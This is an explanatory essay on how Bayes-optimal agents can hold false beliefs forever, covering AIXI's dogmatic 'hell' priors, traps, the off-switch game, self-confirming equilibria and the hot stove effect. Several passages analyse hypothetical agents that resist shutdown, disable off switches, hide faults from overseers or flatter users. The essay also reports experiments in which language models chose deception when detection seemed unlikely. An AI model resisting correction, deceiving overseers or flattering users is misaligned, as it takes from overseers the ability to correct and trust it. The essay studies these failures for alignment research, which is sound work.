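In some tasks, a catastrophe for the agent is also a catastrophe for people. A crash that kills an aircraft's passengers also ends the autopilot's rewards, so an autopilot that fears crashes has some reason to protect the passengers. Designers can try to extend this overlap by penalizing the agent for other kinds of harm. But the agent will fear only the penalties it expects to receive, so they will not deter it from harm it expects nobody to notice.

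### Which mistakes experience corrects

Even if the agent and people have the same interests, the agent may fear the wrong actions. The consequences depend on whether it rates an action too high or too low, and on what the action really does. The following comparison is an inference from the results above and does not appear in this form in any of the papers. "Ruinous" means the action leads into a trap that is as bad for people as for the agent.

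| | The agent rates the action too high | The agent rates the action too low |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless action** | The agent tries it, gets less than it expected and lowers its estimate. | The agent avoids it and may lose reward forever. |
| **Ruinous action** | The agent tries it, and that one trial is the disaster. | The agent avoids it, and the mistake does no harm. |

The left-hand column applies when the agent's estimate is high enough for it to try the action. If an overestimated action still looks worse than the alternatives, the agent leaves it untested, as it would an underestimated one. In the bottom right-hand cell, an agent can underestimate a ruinous action by treating a 90 per cent chance of destruction as a certainty. This error does no harm, because the agent was right to avoid the action anyway.

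Trying an overrated action corrects the agent's estimate of it, but if the action is ruinous, the correction comes too late. The agent is safe from such an action only if its prior and earlier evidence make it fear the action enough before the first trial. The fact that the agent will eventually stop learning does not give it that fear.

The two-action example with a possible trap illustrates this. An agent that gave the trap a probability of 1/3 never tried the unfamiliar action. Suppose another agent gives the trap only 1 per cent and divides the remaining 99 per cent between "never" and "some day" in the original proportions. One trial at step 0 was worth 0.5875 when there was no trap, so it is now worth 0.99 × 0.5875, or about 0.58, while playing safe forever is worth 0.5. The second agent will therefore try the action at some point, and if the trap is real, it will not be able to escape.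 The same is true for any trap probability below about 15 per cent. Both agents are Bayes-optimal and face the same world, and only their priors differ.

Stopping limits how many risks an agent takes. At a 1 per cent risk of destruction per trial, an agent that stops after ten trials has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving, which is a real advantage over agents that must try everything. But the prior also determines whether the agent stops after ten trials or ten thousand, and an action that is certain to destroy the agent will do so on the first trial.

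AIXI's prior depends on the choice of a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The prior looks less arbitrary than one chosen by hand because it favors simple environments, but an environment's simplicity is measured by the length of its shortest program, which varies with the machine just as it would with the programming language. Leike and Hutter found that an unlucky or adversarial choice of machine can make AIXI misbehave drastically. An agent can therefore satisfy the definition of AIXI and still lack the fears that the safety argument requires.

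## How a false belief can shield itself from evidence

A prior can leave out a fear that the agent needs, or include a false fear that no experience will remove. The extreme case is Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, which can keep AIXI following an arbitrary policy. The name refers to people who conform to an ideology because they fear hell.

The construction works because AIXI's definition puts few constraints on the prior. Roughly, a prior counts as universal if it gives every computable environment a probability above zero. A designer can take an ordinary universal prior, divide all its probabilities by 100, give the remaining 99 per cent to one chosen environment, and still have a universal prior. The rule that halves an environment's weight for each additional bit in its program doesn't prevent this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025)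 points out that a designer can choose the universal machine so that this rule produces a dogmatic prior.

### Building hell

The designer first picks any policy that a program could follow, such as "always press the left lever", and defines an environment called hell. As long as the agent follows the policy, hell produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that the ordinary prior gives them. From the agent's first deviation onwards, hell produces a blank observation and a reward of 0 at every step. The policy has to be computable because the program for hell must check each of the agent's actions against it.

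Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy, any ordinary universal prior and any number ε above zero, there is a second universal prior that makes the policy's next action the only optimal one under two conditions. The agent must have followed the policy so far, and the expected value of continuing to follow it must be above ε under the ordinary prior.

The proof gives hell a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2. Only their ratio matters. With ε = 0.01, it is 100 to 1, so hell has a probability of 1/1.01, or about 99 per cent, and the ordinary prior has about 1 per cent.

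These probabilities do not change while the agent conforms. Hell makes the same predictions as the ordinary prior, so Bayes' rule multiplies both probabilities by the same number, and after rescaling, hell remains at 99 per cent, even after a million steps.

Now compare the agent's options. Let V be the value that the ordinary prior expects from continuing with the policy. Hell predicts the same rewards for a conforming agent, so conforming is worth V under both hypotheses. A deviation is worth 0 if hell is real and at most 1 if it is not, so its value is at most

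1/1.01 × 0 + 0.01/1.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0099.

The agent therefore conforms whenever V is above 0.01. Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 0.02 at every step, and the right lever's expected reward under the ordinary prior is 0.9 per step. An agent with the ordinary prior would switch to the right lever. For the dogmatic agent, the expected reward from switching is only 0.0099 × 0.9, or about 0.009 per step, so it keeps pressing the left lever. If the right lever does average 0.9, the agent loses about 98 per cent of the reward it could have had by switching.

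This agent can still learn a great deal about its world. In a later version of the proof, Leike gives every environment a twin that behaves identically while the agent conforms and turns into hell when it deviates. The agent may work out exactly which pair of twins it is in, but with ε = 0.01 it still gives odds of about 99 to 1 that it is in the hellish one. The true environment is among the agent's hypotheses all along, so the error does not come from misspecification.

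The agent could test the belief by deviating once. If it then received anything other than a blank observation and a reward of 0, the probability of hell would fall to exactly zero, and the agent would have the ordinary prior from then on. It doesn't deviate because it assigns a 99 per cent probability to losing everything if it does.

### When the agent breaks out

The threat of hell deters an agent only if the agent has something to lose. If V falls low enough, the small chance that hell isn't real becomes worth taking, and the agent deviates. The threshold depends on the expected value of the best alternative under the ordinary prior. The agent deviates when V drops below 0.0099 if that expected value is 1, or below about 0.005 if it is 0.5.

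After breaking out, the agent acts as it would under the ordinary prior, even if it still thinks it is probably in hell. All actions in hell earn the same reward of 0, so the possibility of being there no longer affects which action it chooses.

A participant in an online discussion of the theorem illustrated the problem with an AIXI that only ever outputs the sentence "I am stupid" because it expects hell if it outputs anything else. Its owners can try to punish it by withholding all reward, which should eventually lead it to output something else. But the participant noted that if ε is small enough, they may not be able to punish it consistently, because a cosmic ray might occasionally trigger a reward accidentally.

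A simplified calculation shows how many unrewarded steps it could take before the agent breaks out. Suppose that after n steps without reward, the agent assigns a probability of 1/(n+2) to a reward of 1 at each later step, and that the ordinary prior expects a value of 1 from some other sentence. With ε = 0.01, the agent breaks out after about 100 unrewarded steps. With ε at one in a billion, it takes about a billion steps, and a single accidental reward along the way would double that number.

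A very short-sighted agent escapes more easily. Leike and Hutter consider a task in which the agent predicts a sequence of bits and earns a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. A dogmatic prior can commit AIXI to a policy that gets only every third bit right, for an average reward of 1/3, although random guessing would average 1/2. But if AIXI cares only about the next reward, it learns to predict the sequence under any universal prior. Once such an agent can tell that the policy is about to get a bit wrong, it expects almost no reward from following the policy at that step, so it risks almost nothing by deviating. A more far-sighted agent also counts the correct predictions still to come, which keep V above the threshold.

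### Almost any behavior can be optimal

The theorem allows AIXI to eventually stop acting on the false belief, but a designer can delay this until it has little effect. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy and any chosen margin, there is a universal prior that keeps AIXI's value within that margin of the policy's value in every environment.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin of 0.01, AIXI has to follow the policy for only the first 44 steps, because all later steps together carry less than 1 per cent of the weight. If there are finitely many possible actions and observations, only finitely many histories can occur in those 44 steps. After each history, the policy's expected reward under the ordinary prior is above zero, because that prior always gives some probability to rewards arriving soon. If the designer sets ε below the smallest of these expected rewards, AIXI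 has no reason to deviate from the policy during the 44 steps. This ε may have to be extremely small, but the theorem allows any value above zero.

The result is stronger if the agent has a finite lifetime, meaning that rewards after some final step have no weight. For any policy, there is then a universal prior under which that policy's actions are the only optimal ones for the agent's whole life. Leike and Hutter call this result "With Finite Lifetime Every Policy is an AIXI".

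"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" describes another bad prior, for agents with a finite lifetime. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. Each program on the universal machine begins with a secret key containing one random bit per step. Where the key has a 1, the machine swaps the two actions before passing the agent's choice to the environment. All keys are equally probable, so the agent expects the same from both actions. It can't learn from past steps which action is better, because each step has its own bit. Under this "indifference prior", every policy is optimal, and the agent's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

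These results also affect the definition of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. It scores a policy by its value across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. *From AGI to ASI* describes AIXI as the upper bound of this measure, which is true when the agent and the measure use the same prior. But if AIXI has a suitable dogmatic prior and the measure has an ordinary one, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

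Changing the prior in the intelligence measure can make any version of AIXI score close to 0. The new prior puts nearly all its weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. A policy that starts with a different action then scores close to 1. Under yet another prior, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because it depends on the choice of universal machine.

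### Why predictors escape and agents do not

The same choice of machine matters much less for prediction. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting a sequence of symbols with a universal prior, a method now called Solomonoff induction. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes the prior's dependence on the machine as a well-known problem and gives the standard response that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains mathematically that the probabilities two universal machines assign to any sequence differ by at most a constant factor, so theorists have treated the choice as largely insignificant.

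Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, measures the loss from a poor prior in bits. A predictor loses one bit when it gave a probability of 1/2 to what happened, and two bits when it gave 1/4. Over an entire infinite sequence, Solomonoff induction's extra loss relative to any rival that a program can describe is at most the length in bits of the shortest such program. Changing the machine that runs the programs changes this limit by a constant. Young warns that a poor enough machine can make the limit arbitrarily high, but it is always finite.

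The dogmatic prior is hardly bad by this measure. With ε = 0.01, any program for the ordinary machine also runs on the dogmatic machine with seven extra bits in front. A predictor using the dogmatic prior would therefore lose at most seven bits more than one using the ordinary prior, however long it ran. But an agent with the dogmatic prior can lose 98 per cent of its reward at every step.

A predictor receives the next symbol whatever it predicted, so a wrong hypothesis loses its weight as its errors accumulate. An agent's actions, however, determine which data it receives. Overturning odds of 100 to 1 takes about seven bits of evidence, and an agent gets none from a step on which it conforms to the false belief. Therefore, no such invariance theorem can hold for AIXI.

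### Are such priors too contrived to matter?

Nobody would write this hell into a prior by accident. Leike and Hutter say that people should regard the machines behind their bad priors as unnatural. One participant in the online discussion guessed that an ordinary programming language such as C++, with nothing strange added, would avoid the problem, but conceded that nobody knew. Another had the same instinct but pointed out that it was unproven.

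A proof would probably need a definition of a natural machine, and attempts to find one have failed. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to base one on how easily universal machines simulate each other. Any universal machine can simulate any other, but some simulations need longer translation programs. Müller treated shorter translations as more probable and looked for a set of weights over the machines that would stay the same when he redistributed each machine's weight according to these probabilities, but no such set exists.

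Another proposal is to accept only machines that short programs can translate to and from a reference machine. This doesn't clearly exclude dogmatic ones. Translation in one direction takes seven bits when ε is 0.01. In the other direction, the length depends mainly on how complicated the reference machine, the policy and ε are, and "output the same sentence forever" is a simple policy. The proposal also leaves open which reference machine to use.

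Averaging over all universal machines doesn't let a designer avoid the choice, because the designer still has to choose the weights. Young proved that every average with positive weights that a program can approximate from below is a universal prior, and that every universal prior is an average of this kind. The averages therefore include the dogmatic priors.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that people could simply agree on one reference machine, and argues that the specific choice matters little if the machine keeps certain constants small. But the paper is about prediction, where a dogma adds only a few bits of loss. For an agent, agreement would help only if the chosen machine had no harmful dogmas, and agreeing on a machine does not show that it has none. *From AGI to ASI* maintains that AIXI's prior is not arbitrary, because it is motivated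 by the mathematics of information. That motivation supports giving more weight to simple environments, but it does not determine which machine should be used to measure simplicity.

The objection still has some merit. The theorem shows that some universal priors are dogmatic, but gives no reason to think that most are or that a sensible designer would end up with one. However, AIXI explores incompletely even with an ordinary prior, since Orseau's proof covers every fixed prior. If dogmatic priors are unnatural, that limits how badly AIXI is likely to behave, but doesn't guarantee that it will correct its false beliefs.

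AIXI also treats its own death as a reward of 0 forever, the same as hell, so a reasonable prior must give some actions a high probability of a hell-like result. The dogmatic prior is unreasonable because it gives the same high probability to every deviation from an arbitrary policy.

A designer could remove hell from the agent's list of hypotheses. Leike and Hutter mention that this works for a Bayes-optimal agent that considers only ergodic environments of a standard type and looks further and further ahead as it ages. Such an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, but it is also certain that it can recover from any mistake, so it has no reason to avoid real traps.

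### A rule of minimum exploration

The designer could instead leave the prior alone and require the agent to explore at some minimum rate. Meulemans and colleagues say that adding exploration, for example by Thompson sampling, can reduce the problem. Leike and Hutter agree but add that the exploring agent BayesExp has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Cohen and colleagues' theorem implies that this behavior ends in the agent's destruction or incapacity unless the dangers go away.

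Participants in the online discussion disagreed about whether a moderate exploration rate could avoid both problems. One hoped so, suspecting that a rate that works well with most priors would be easier to find than a prior that explores well. Another replied with a thought experiment in which two theories of physics fit all the observations so far. An experiment could tell them apart, but it would destroy the universe if the first theory is true. Whether anyone should run the experiment depends on how probable the first theory is. A rate that ignores the prior therefore cannot be right in general, so the designer still needs a good prior.

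The reply also noted that a prior can make an agent explore more after some observations and less after others, which a single rate cannot do. An operator could force the agent to try things during an early learning phase, but would then have to know which trials are safe.

### The fear protects good and bad policies alike

The theorem applies to any policy that brings in some reward. The policy could be "never open the valve that floods the town" or "never tell the operators about a fault". With the right prior, AIXI will keep to either one for the same reason and with the same confidence.

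One participant thought the same mechanism would have both good and bad effects in people. It would discourage them from experimenting with suicide, but also from experimenting with leaving a religion or breaking any other frightening taboo. Another participant brought up the belief that the sun will not rise tomorrow unless people sacrifice someone today. Those who hold this belief have no proof, but they can't test it without skipping the sacrifice and risking that the sun won't rise.

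People usually have other sources of evidence. They can watch what happens to someone who leaves the religion, or visit a country that makes no sacrifices and see that the sun rises there too. This would not help the dogmatic agent, because it believes that hell begins only if the agent itself deviates. It would therefore expect to see others break the rule unharmed whether or not hell is real.

The theorem shows that an agent's fear of an action can survive unlimited experience, even if the agent reasons perfectly. The safety argument also needs the feared actions to be the ones that would harm people, which the theorem does not show. Designers who knew a safe policy could in principle choose a prior that holds the agent to it, but a prior from another source could just as well hold the agent to a harmful policy.

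The break-out condition also weakens the protection of a good policy. Suppose the protected policy is to obey the overseers. An agent with a discount factor of 0.999 has been receiving a reward of 1/2 at every step, and it learns that the overseers will switch it off in five steps, after which it will receive nothing. This is its last chance to resist. The next five steps carry about 0.5 per cent of the total weight, so obeying is worth half of that, or about 0.0025. The agent still thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that resisting leads to hell. But if the ordinary prior is confident that resisting would keep the reward at 1/2 forever, resisting is worth 0.0099 × 0.5, or about 0.005. That is more than obeying is worth, so the agent resists.

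## False beliefs about overseers, people and untried strategies

A dogmatic prior can hold an agent to almost any policy, but somebody has to construct it. A single piece of bad luck can give an ordinary agent a false belief that lasts just as long. The argument that incomplete learning is dangerous concerns beliefs of this kind:

1. The agent holds a false belief.
2. Because of that belief, every action that would reveal the error looks worse to the agent than some other action, so the agent never takes one.
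3. The belief matters for safety. An agent that acts on it harms people, or avoids the people who could have prevented the harm.

If all three premises hold, the agent can keep doing harm for as long as it runs, and its own experience will not correct it.

### An agent that stops asking for help

Suppose at each step an agent can act alone, which always gives a reward of 0.5, or ask a person for help. Asking succeeds with probability 0.8 if the person is competent and 0.3 if not. Success gives a reward of 1 and failure gives 0. The agent initially assigns a probability of 0.3 to the person being competent, and its discount factor is 0.9.

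The first request succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45. That is less than 0.5, so an agent that cared only about the next reward would never ask. A Bayes-optimal agent also counts what it would learn. A success would raise the probability that the person is competent to 0.533, and the chance that the next request succeeds to 0.567. Consider the plan of asking once, then asking forever after a success and acting alone forever after a failure. The first step carries a tenth of the total weight, so the plan is worth

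0.1 × 0.45 + 0.9 × (0.45 × 0.567 + 0.55 × 0.5) ≈ 0.522.

This beats 0.5, so the agent asks.

If the request fails, the probability that the person is competent falls to 0.06/0.55, or 0.109, by Bayes' rule. Asking is worthwhile only above about 0.13, even counting what the agent could learn from later requests, so the agent acts alone. Acting alone yields 0.5 whatever the person is like, so the probability stays at 0.109 and the agent never asks again.

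A competent person fails on the first request one time in five, so at least one in five of the agents paired with one stops asking forever. Some others succeed at first and stop after later failures, which brings the total to about 26 per cent. The agents that stop earn 0.5 per step when they could have averaged 0.8.

If these agents' prior is accurate, about eight in nine of those that stop after a first failure are working with an incompetent person. The ninth is working with a competent one, and how much harm it causes by stopping depends on the task. If the person would have helped it schedule meetings, stopping causes some inefficiency. If the person would have warned it that a valve setting was dangerous, the third premise also holds.

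The example assumes that the agent can learn about the person only by asking. If the person offered advice unasked, and the agent could later check whether the advice was right, the agent could recover from its mistake.

A false belief is self-confirming if it leads to actions whose results never contradict it. The term comes from game theory. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Levine and Fudenberg (1993) described situations in which each player responds as well as possible to their beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play but may be wrong about situations that never arise. The players could learn the truth only by experimenting, and *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* notes that they often have little incentive to do so.

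### Overseers thought useless or hostile

An agent's beliefs about its overseer affect whether it will let the overseer stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that wants to maximize a human's utility but is unsure what the human wants. The robot has a plan whose utility to the human is U, which may be positive or negative. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, for a utility of 0; or propose the plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

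Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is rational and allows the plan exactly when U is at least 0, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, because the robot learns from the human's decision whether the plan is good before it acts.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) recounts an example by Stuart Russell. A robot, Rob, is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks her utility from it is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and her average utility when she approves is 30, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

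Rob loses this reason to ask if it thinks Alice's decisions are unrelated to her utility. If she pressed the switch at random, Rob would learn nothing about her utility from the press. Sometimes a robot should ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult aboard, which should not give the child an off switch.

For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution, they derived a formula for the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options:

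variance × responsiveness − |mean| × probability of correction.

The mean and variance describe the robot's beliefs about U. Responsiveness measures how much more readily the human allows the plan as U rises. A correction is a decision that overrides what the robot would have done alone. If the robot thinks the human is useless, responsiveness is zero. If it thinks the human is hostile, and more likely to block a plan the better it is, responsiveness is negative. The robot gains nothing by deferring to the human in either case. Overconfidence also reduces the gain from deferring, because it shrinks the variance. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot with too much uncertainty will defer so often that it is of little use.

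Neth shows that a slight doubt about the human can be enough. Suppose Rob is more confident, and places Alice's utility between −10 and 90. Booking at once is then worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Now suppose that Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, because she lies, deceives herself or Rob mishears her. Asking is now worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

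This falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent, and Rob books without asking. With the original range of −40 to 60, the same calculation gives 18 − 26ε, so Rob would keep asking until ε reached about 31 per cent. Rob's deference therefore depends on its prior. Russell and his colleagues had hoped that if an AI was uncertain about human preferences, its designers wouldn't need to specify those preferences correctly, but Neth suspects that specifying the right prior is just as hard.

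Deference also depends on whether the agent values what it would learn. A 1967 theorem by I. J. Good implies that an agent never expects free information to make it worse off. The theorem assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that real AI agents will meet these conditions. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to receive free information, because evidence can mislead. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable, so a sensible agent should allow that it may update incorrectly.

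Even an agent that values information may refuse to defer, because deferring means letting Alice's answer decide. If ε is 2 per cent, asking Alice and obeying her is worth about 39.7 to the confident Rob. Asking her while free to ignore her answer is worth 40, because Rob will book the hotel whatever she says.

The off-switch game is played only once, so it does not show how Rob's doubts would develop. In a repeated version, they could become self-confirming. Suppose Alice's answers are always accurate, but the confident Rob thinks 5 per cent of them are misleading. Because Rob never asks, it gets no evidence about her answers, though it might still find out whether she enjoyed the hotel. Similarly, a robot that disables its switch because it expects senseless interruptions gets no chance to observe sensible ones.

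Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left repeated play for later work. They noted that if the robot can learn about U from other sources, it may disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself. The argument for deference does not apply to the agents considered in *The Veto Variable* (2026), which regard their goals as settled and human intervention as interference with no corrective value.

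An agent's doubts about its overseers may be correct. *The Veto Variable* cites a result by Smitha Milli and colleagues that when people are not perfectly rational, an agent can sometimes serve them better by acting on their underlying preferences than by following their literal instructions. But the agent needs a good model of what they want. An agent with a bad model can reach the same conclusion by the same reasoning, and if it then ignores its overseers, they can't easily correct the model.

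### Misreading what people want

Suppose an AI system believes its users want agreement and would resent correction. It never corrects them, so it doesn't learn how they would react. This is incomplete learning if the system gives some probability to users welcoming correction, in which case enough corrections would reveal the truth.

The cause may instead be misspecification, which means that none of the hypotheses the agent can consider is true. Experiments may then not help. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give the example of an instructor who praises or criticizes students after each performance. The performances actually vary at random and her comments have no effect, but she assumes that each performance equals the previous one plus the effect of her comment and some noise.

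Suppose a teacher praises performances above the average and criticizes those below it. Students who did badly tend to do better next time, and students who did well tend to do worse, because extreme results are rarely repeated. The criticized students improve by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, and the praised ones decline by the same amount. She concludes that criticism works and praise does harm. She makes this mistake because her hypotheses leave out the possibility that the changes are due to chance, not because she experiments too little, since she tries both praise and criticism constantly.

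Esponda and Pouzo's Berk-Nash equilibrium describes where such an agent can settle. The agent acts optimally given its beliefs, and it holds whichever of the beliefs it can entertain best fit the data its actions produce. If the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, the equilibrium is self-confirming. The definition also covers agents like the instructor, whose beliefs remain wrong despite constant experimentation.

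Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, used this framework to explain sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. In their model, an agent either agrees with a mistaken user or corrects the mistake. Users approve of agreement with probability p and of correction with probability q. The agent wrongly assumes that these two probabilities add up to 1. It estimates a single number θ, the chance that agreement wins approval, and takes the chance for correction to be 1 − θ. It therefore cannot represent users who like both. If the agent agrees in a share s of its answers, the best-fitting value is

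θ = s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − q).

The agent prefers to agree whenever θ is above 0.5.

Suppose users approve of 60 per cent of agreements and 90 per cent of corrections, but the agent assumes the two rates sum to 100 per cent. If it always agrees, it sees 60 per cent approval, concludes that users would approve of only 40 per cent of corrections, and goes on agreeing. Correcting one answer in ten does not change this, because θ is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55, still above 0.5. The agent would come to favour corrections only if they made up more than a fifth of its answers. An agent that estimated the two rates separately would probably need only a few dozen corrections in all to learn that users prefer them.

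If users rarely approve of either response, the agent keeps switching between the two. Suppose users approve of 20 per cent of agreements and 40 per cent of corrections. While the agent agrees, it comes to believe that corrections would win 80 per cent approval, so it switches. Once it is correcting users, it comes to believe that agreement would win 60 per cent, so it switches back.

Xu and colleagues proved that honesty is the only behavior that can last in this model if users approve of more than half of the corrections and fewer than half of the agreements. For an agent without the false assumption, the same result holds as long as users prefer correction to agreement. The same mathematics applies to an agent that treats fluency as a sign of accuracy and so learns to produce confident falsehoods.

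To test the predictions, Xu and colleagues ran experiments on six language models from 2024 and 2025: two Qwen models, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. Each question contained an error, such as the claim that the earth is flat, and the model could only agree with it or correct it. They instructed the model to maximize a "User Satisfaction Score" of 0 or 1 and to look at which answers had earned rewards. They tried 100 combinations of the two approval rates. For each one, they ran 50 rounds, showing the model its ten most recent results, and repeated the run ten times.

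The results broadly matched the theory. When only corrections were likely to win approval, the median rate of agreement was close to zero in all six models. When only agreement was likely to win approval, the models agreed almost all the time. Results varied widely when both were likely to win approval, and the models generally switched between them most often when neither was.

These results don't show that the models hold the theory's false assumption, because a simple learner that repeats rewarded choices and abandons unrewarded ones would also switch most often when rewards are rare. The models learned only from text in their prompts, with no change to their parameters, and remembered only ten results. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about sycophancy that arises in training, where a system has far more data and far more than two possible answers.

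Misspecification also undermines the obvious remedy of making the agent explore more. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, studied Thompson sampling with two hypotheses, both false. Suppose that acting alone yields an average reward of 0.5 and asking for help yields 0.8, with random noise in both cases. One hypothesis predicts 0.6 for acting alone and 0.2 for asking, while the other predicts 0.2 for acting alone and 0.7 for asking. Whichever action the agent takes, the results better fit the hypothesis that favors that action.

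Dai and colleagues proved that in such cases the agent eventually becomes certain of one hypothesis, and that which one depends partly on chance. An agent that began by trying both options may therefore end up almost always acting alone. Acting alone here produces misleading evidence, whereas in the earlier example it produced no evidence about the person. In other cases, the action that seems best under each hypothesis produces evidence against that hypothesis, so the agent switches between them forever.

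### Cooperation that nobody tries

An agent may also be wrong about how others would respond to something it has never done. Suppose an AI system believes that its overseers would shut it down if it reported its own faults. It therefore hides them and never learns that the overseers would have repaired it.

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *Superstition and rational learning*, examined which false beliefs can survive among rational, patient people who experiment. One of their examples has three players who move in turn. Each can pass or end the game by taking 1, which leaves the other two with nothing. If all three pass, each gets 2. The third player would pass, since 2 is more than 1. But if the second player wrongly expects the third to take the 1, the second would take it first. The first player correctly foresees this and takes the 1 immediately.

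The players end up with 1, 0 and 0 when they could have had 2 each. Only the second player holds a false belief, and in normal play the game ends before that player can test it. On the rare occasions when the second player does get a move, experimenting has little value because the results would be useful only the next time that happened. *Superstition and Rational Learning* therefore concludes that false beliefs about situations two or more steps away from normal play last longer than those a player can test at any time.

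This could affect an agent's beliefs about its overseers. An agent that works with people every day can easily learn how they react to ordinary requests, but it has few chances, and little reason, to learn how they would behave in an emergency, when cooperation may matter most.

Governments face a similar problem. *Self confirming equilibrium and lucas critique* points out that if a government never tries a policy because of a false belief about its effects, nobody gets new data, so the mistake is likely to persist. One remedy is to give decision-makers information about more than the results of their own choices. For example, records of how overseers had treated other agents that reported faults could correct the AI system's belief without requiring it to take the risk itself. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, studied players who suspect that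 all their hypotheses may be wrong, and proved that more informative feedback reduces the set of behaviors that can persist. Greater caution had a less reliable effect.

### False beliefs that restrain an agent

The main objection to the danger argument is that a false belief can also prevent harm. An agent that overestimates how closely people are watching it may behave well even when nobody is watching. Since it never misbehaves, it never discovers that it could do so undetected. The first two premises of the danger argument hold in this case, but learning the truth would make the agent more dangerous.

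In a second experiment by Xu and colleagues, the same six models chose repeatedly between an honest action and a deceptive one that brought a higher reward if it went undetected. Models told that detection was very unlikely kept choosing deception, even when the experimenters made detection certain. Models told that detection was very likely stayed honest even when there was no risk of it. When the instructions left the risk open, behavior fell in between. But the experimenters had supplied the beliefs, so the models may simply have been following instructions. In the accompanying theory, an agent that could come to believe either that deception is worthwhile or that it isn't may remain honest only because it never tries deception. Xu and colleagues call this a "self-confirming equilibrium of ignorance" and consider it brittle.

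A false fear of punishment may not last if the agent can easily test it. Fudenberg and Levine imagine a society that teaches children that lightning strikes criminals. Patient, rational young people would commit a few crimes to see what happened, discover that lightning strikes the innocent just as often, and keep committing crimes. They contrast this with a law in the Code of Hammurabi, under which an accused person had to leap into a river. If the accused drowned, the accuser took their house. If the accused survived, the accuser was put to death. The law discouraged false accusations because people wrongly believed that the guilty were more likely to drown. An accuser could test that belief only after a crime, and crimes were rare, so the belief could survive.

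A belief in constant surveillance is more like the belief about lightning, because an agent can test it every day. Whether it does depends on the punishment it expects. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step by following the rules and could earn 1 per step by breaking them unnoticed, and it thinks that people notice either every violation or none. If it loses only that step's reward for a noticed violation, it faces the same choice as in the two-action example, and with a discount factor of 0.9 it will test the belief if it sees more than a 1 in 11 chance of being unwatched. If it expects people to respond by switching it off forever, that chance has to be above one half, however patient the agent is.

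The fear of permanent shutdown therefore restrains the agent more reliably than the fear of a small penalty does, but it also gives the agent more reason to hide its mistakes and resist its overseers.

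## The hot stove effect in people and organizations

Many people behave like the agent that stopped asking for help after one failed request. A diner who has one bad meal at a restaurant and never goes back won't find out whether the meal was typical. Psychologists and organization theorists call this the hot stove effect. A learner who avoids an option after a bad early experience continues to underestimate it, because avoiding it brings no new evidence. This happens even to learners that simply repeat what went well and avoid what went badly, without planning ahead or reasoning perfectly as a Bayes-optimal agent does.

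Denrell and March (2001) named the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after Mark Twain's cat. As *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* retells the story, the cat sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on a lid again, not even a cold one. Denrell and March showed that learning from experience can make people and organizations seem to dislike risk and resist change, even when they lack the traits usually used to explain this common behavior, such as a dislike of uncertainty.

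### How a fair gamble comes to look bad

Suppose an option pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, so its true mean is 0. A learner tries it once. If the learner loses, it never tries the option again. If it wins, it tries once more and estimates the mean by averaging the two payoffs.

Half of all learners lose at once and keep an estimate of −1. A quarter win twice and end with an estimate of +1. The remaining quarter win and then lose, and end with 0. The average final estimate is

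1/2 × (−1) + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = −0.25.

The payoffs are unbiased. Among four typical learners, two lose once and stop, one wins twice, and one wins and then loses, so together they receive three payoffs of +1 and three of −1. The estimates are biased because each learner forms its own, and the two that lose first base theirs on a single payoff. If every learner had to try the option twice, the average estimate would be 0.

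Learners underestimate riskier options more. If the payoffs were +10 and −10, the average estimate would be −2.5, while everyone would estimate 0 for a safe option that always paid 0. Half the learners would abandon the gamble only because of their own results, though an observer might conclude that they disliked risk. Denrell and March found a similar bias against novel options. A new practice often gives its worst results while people are still learning to use it, and they may drop it before it improves.

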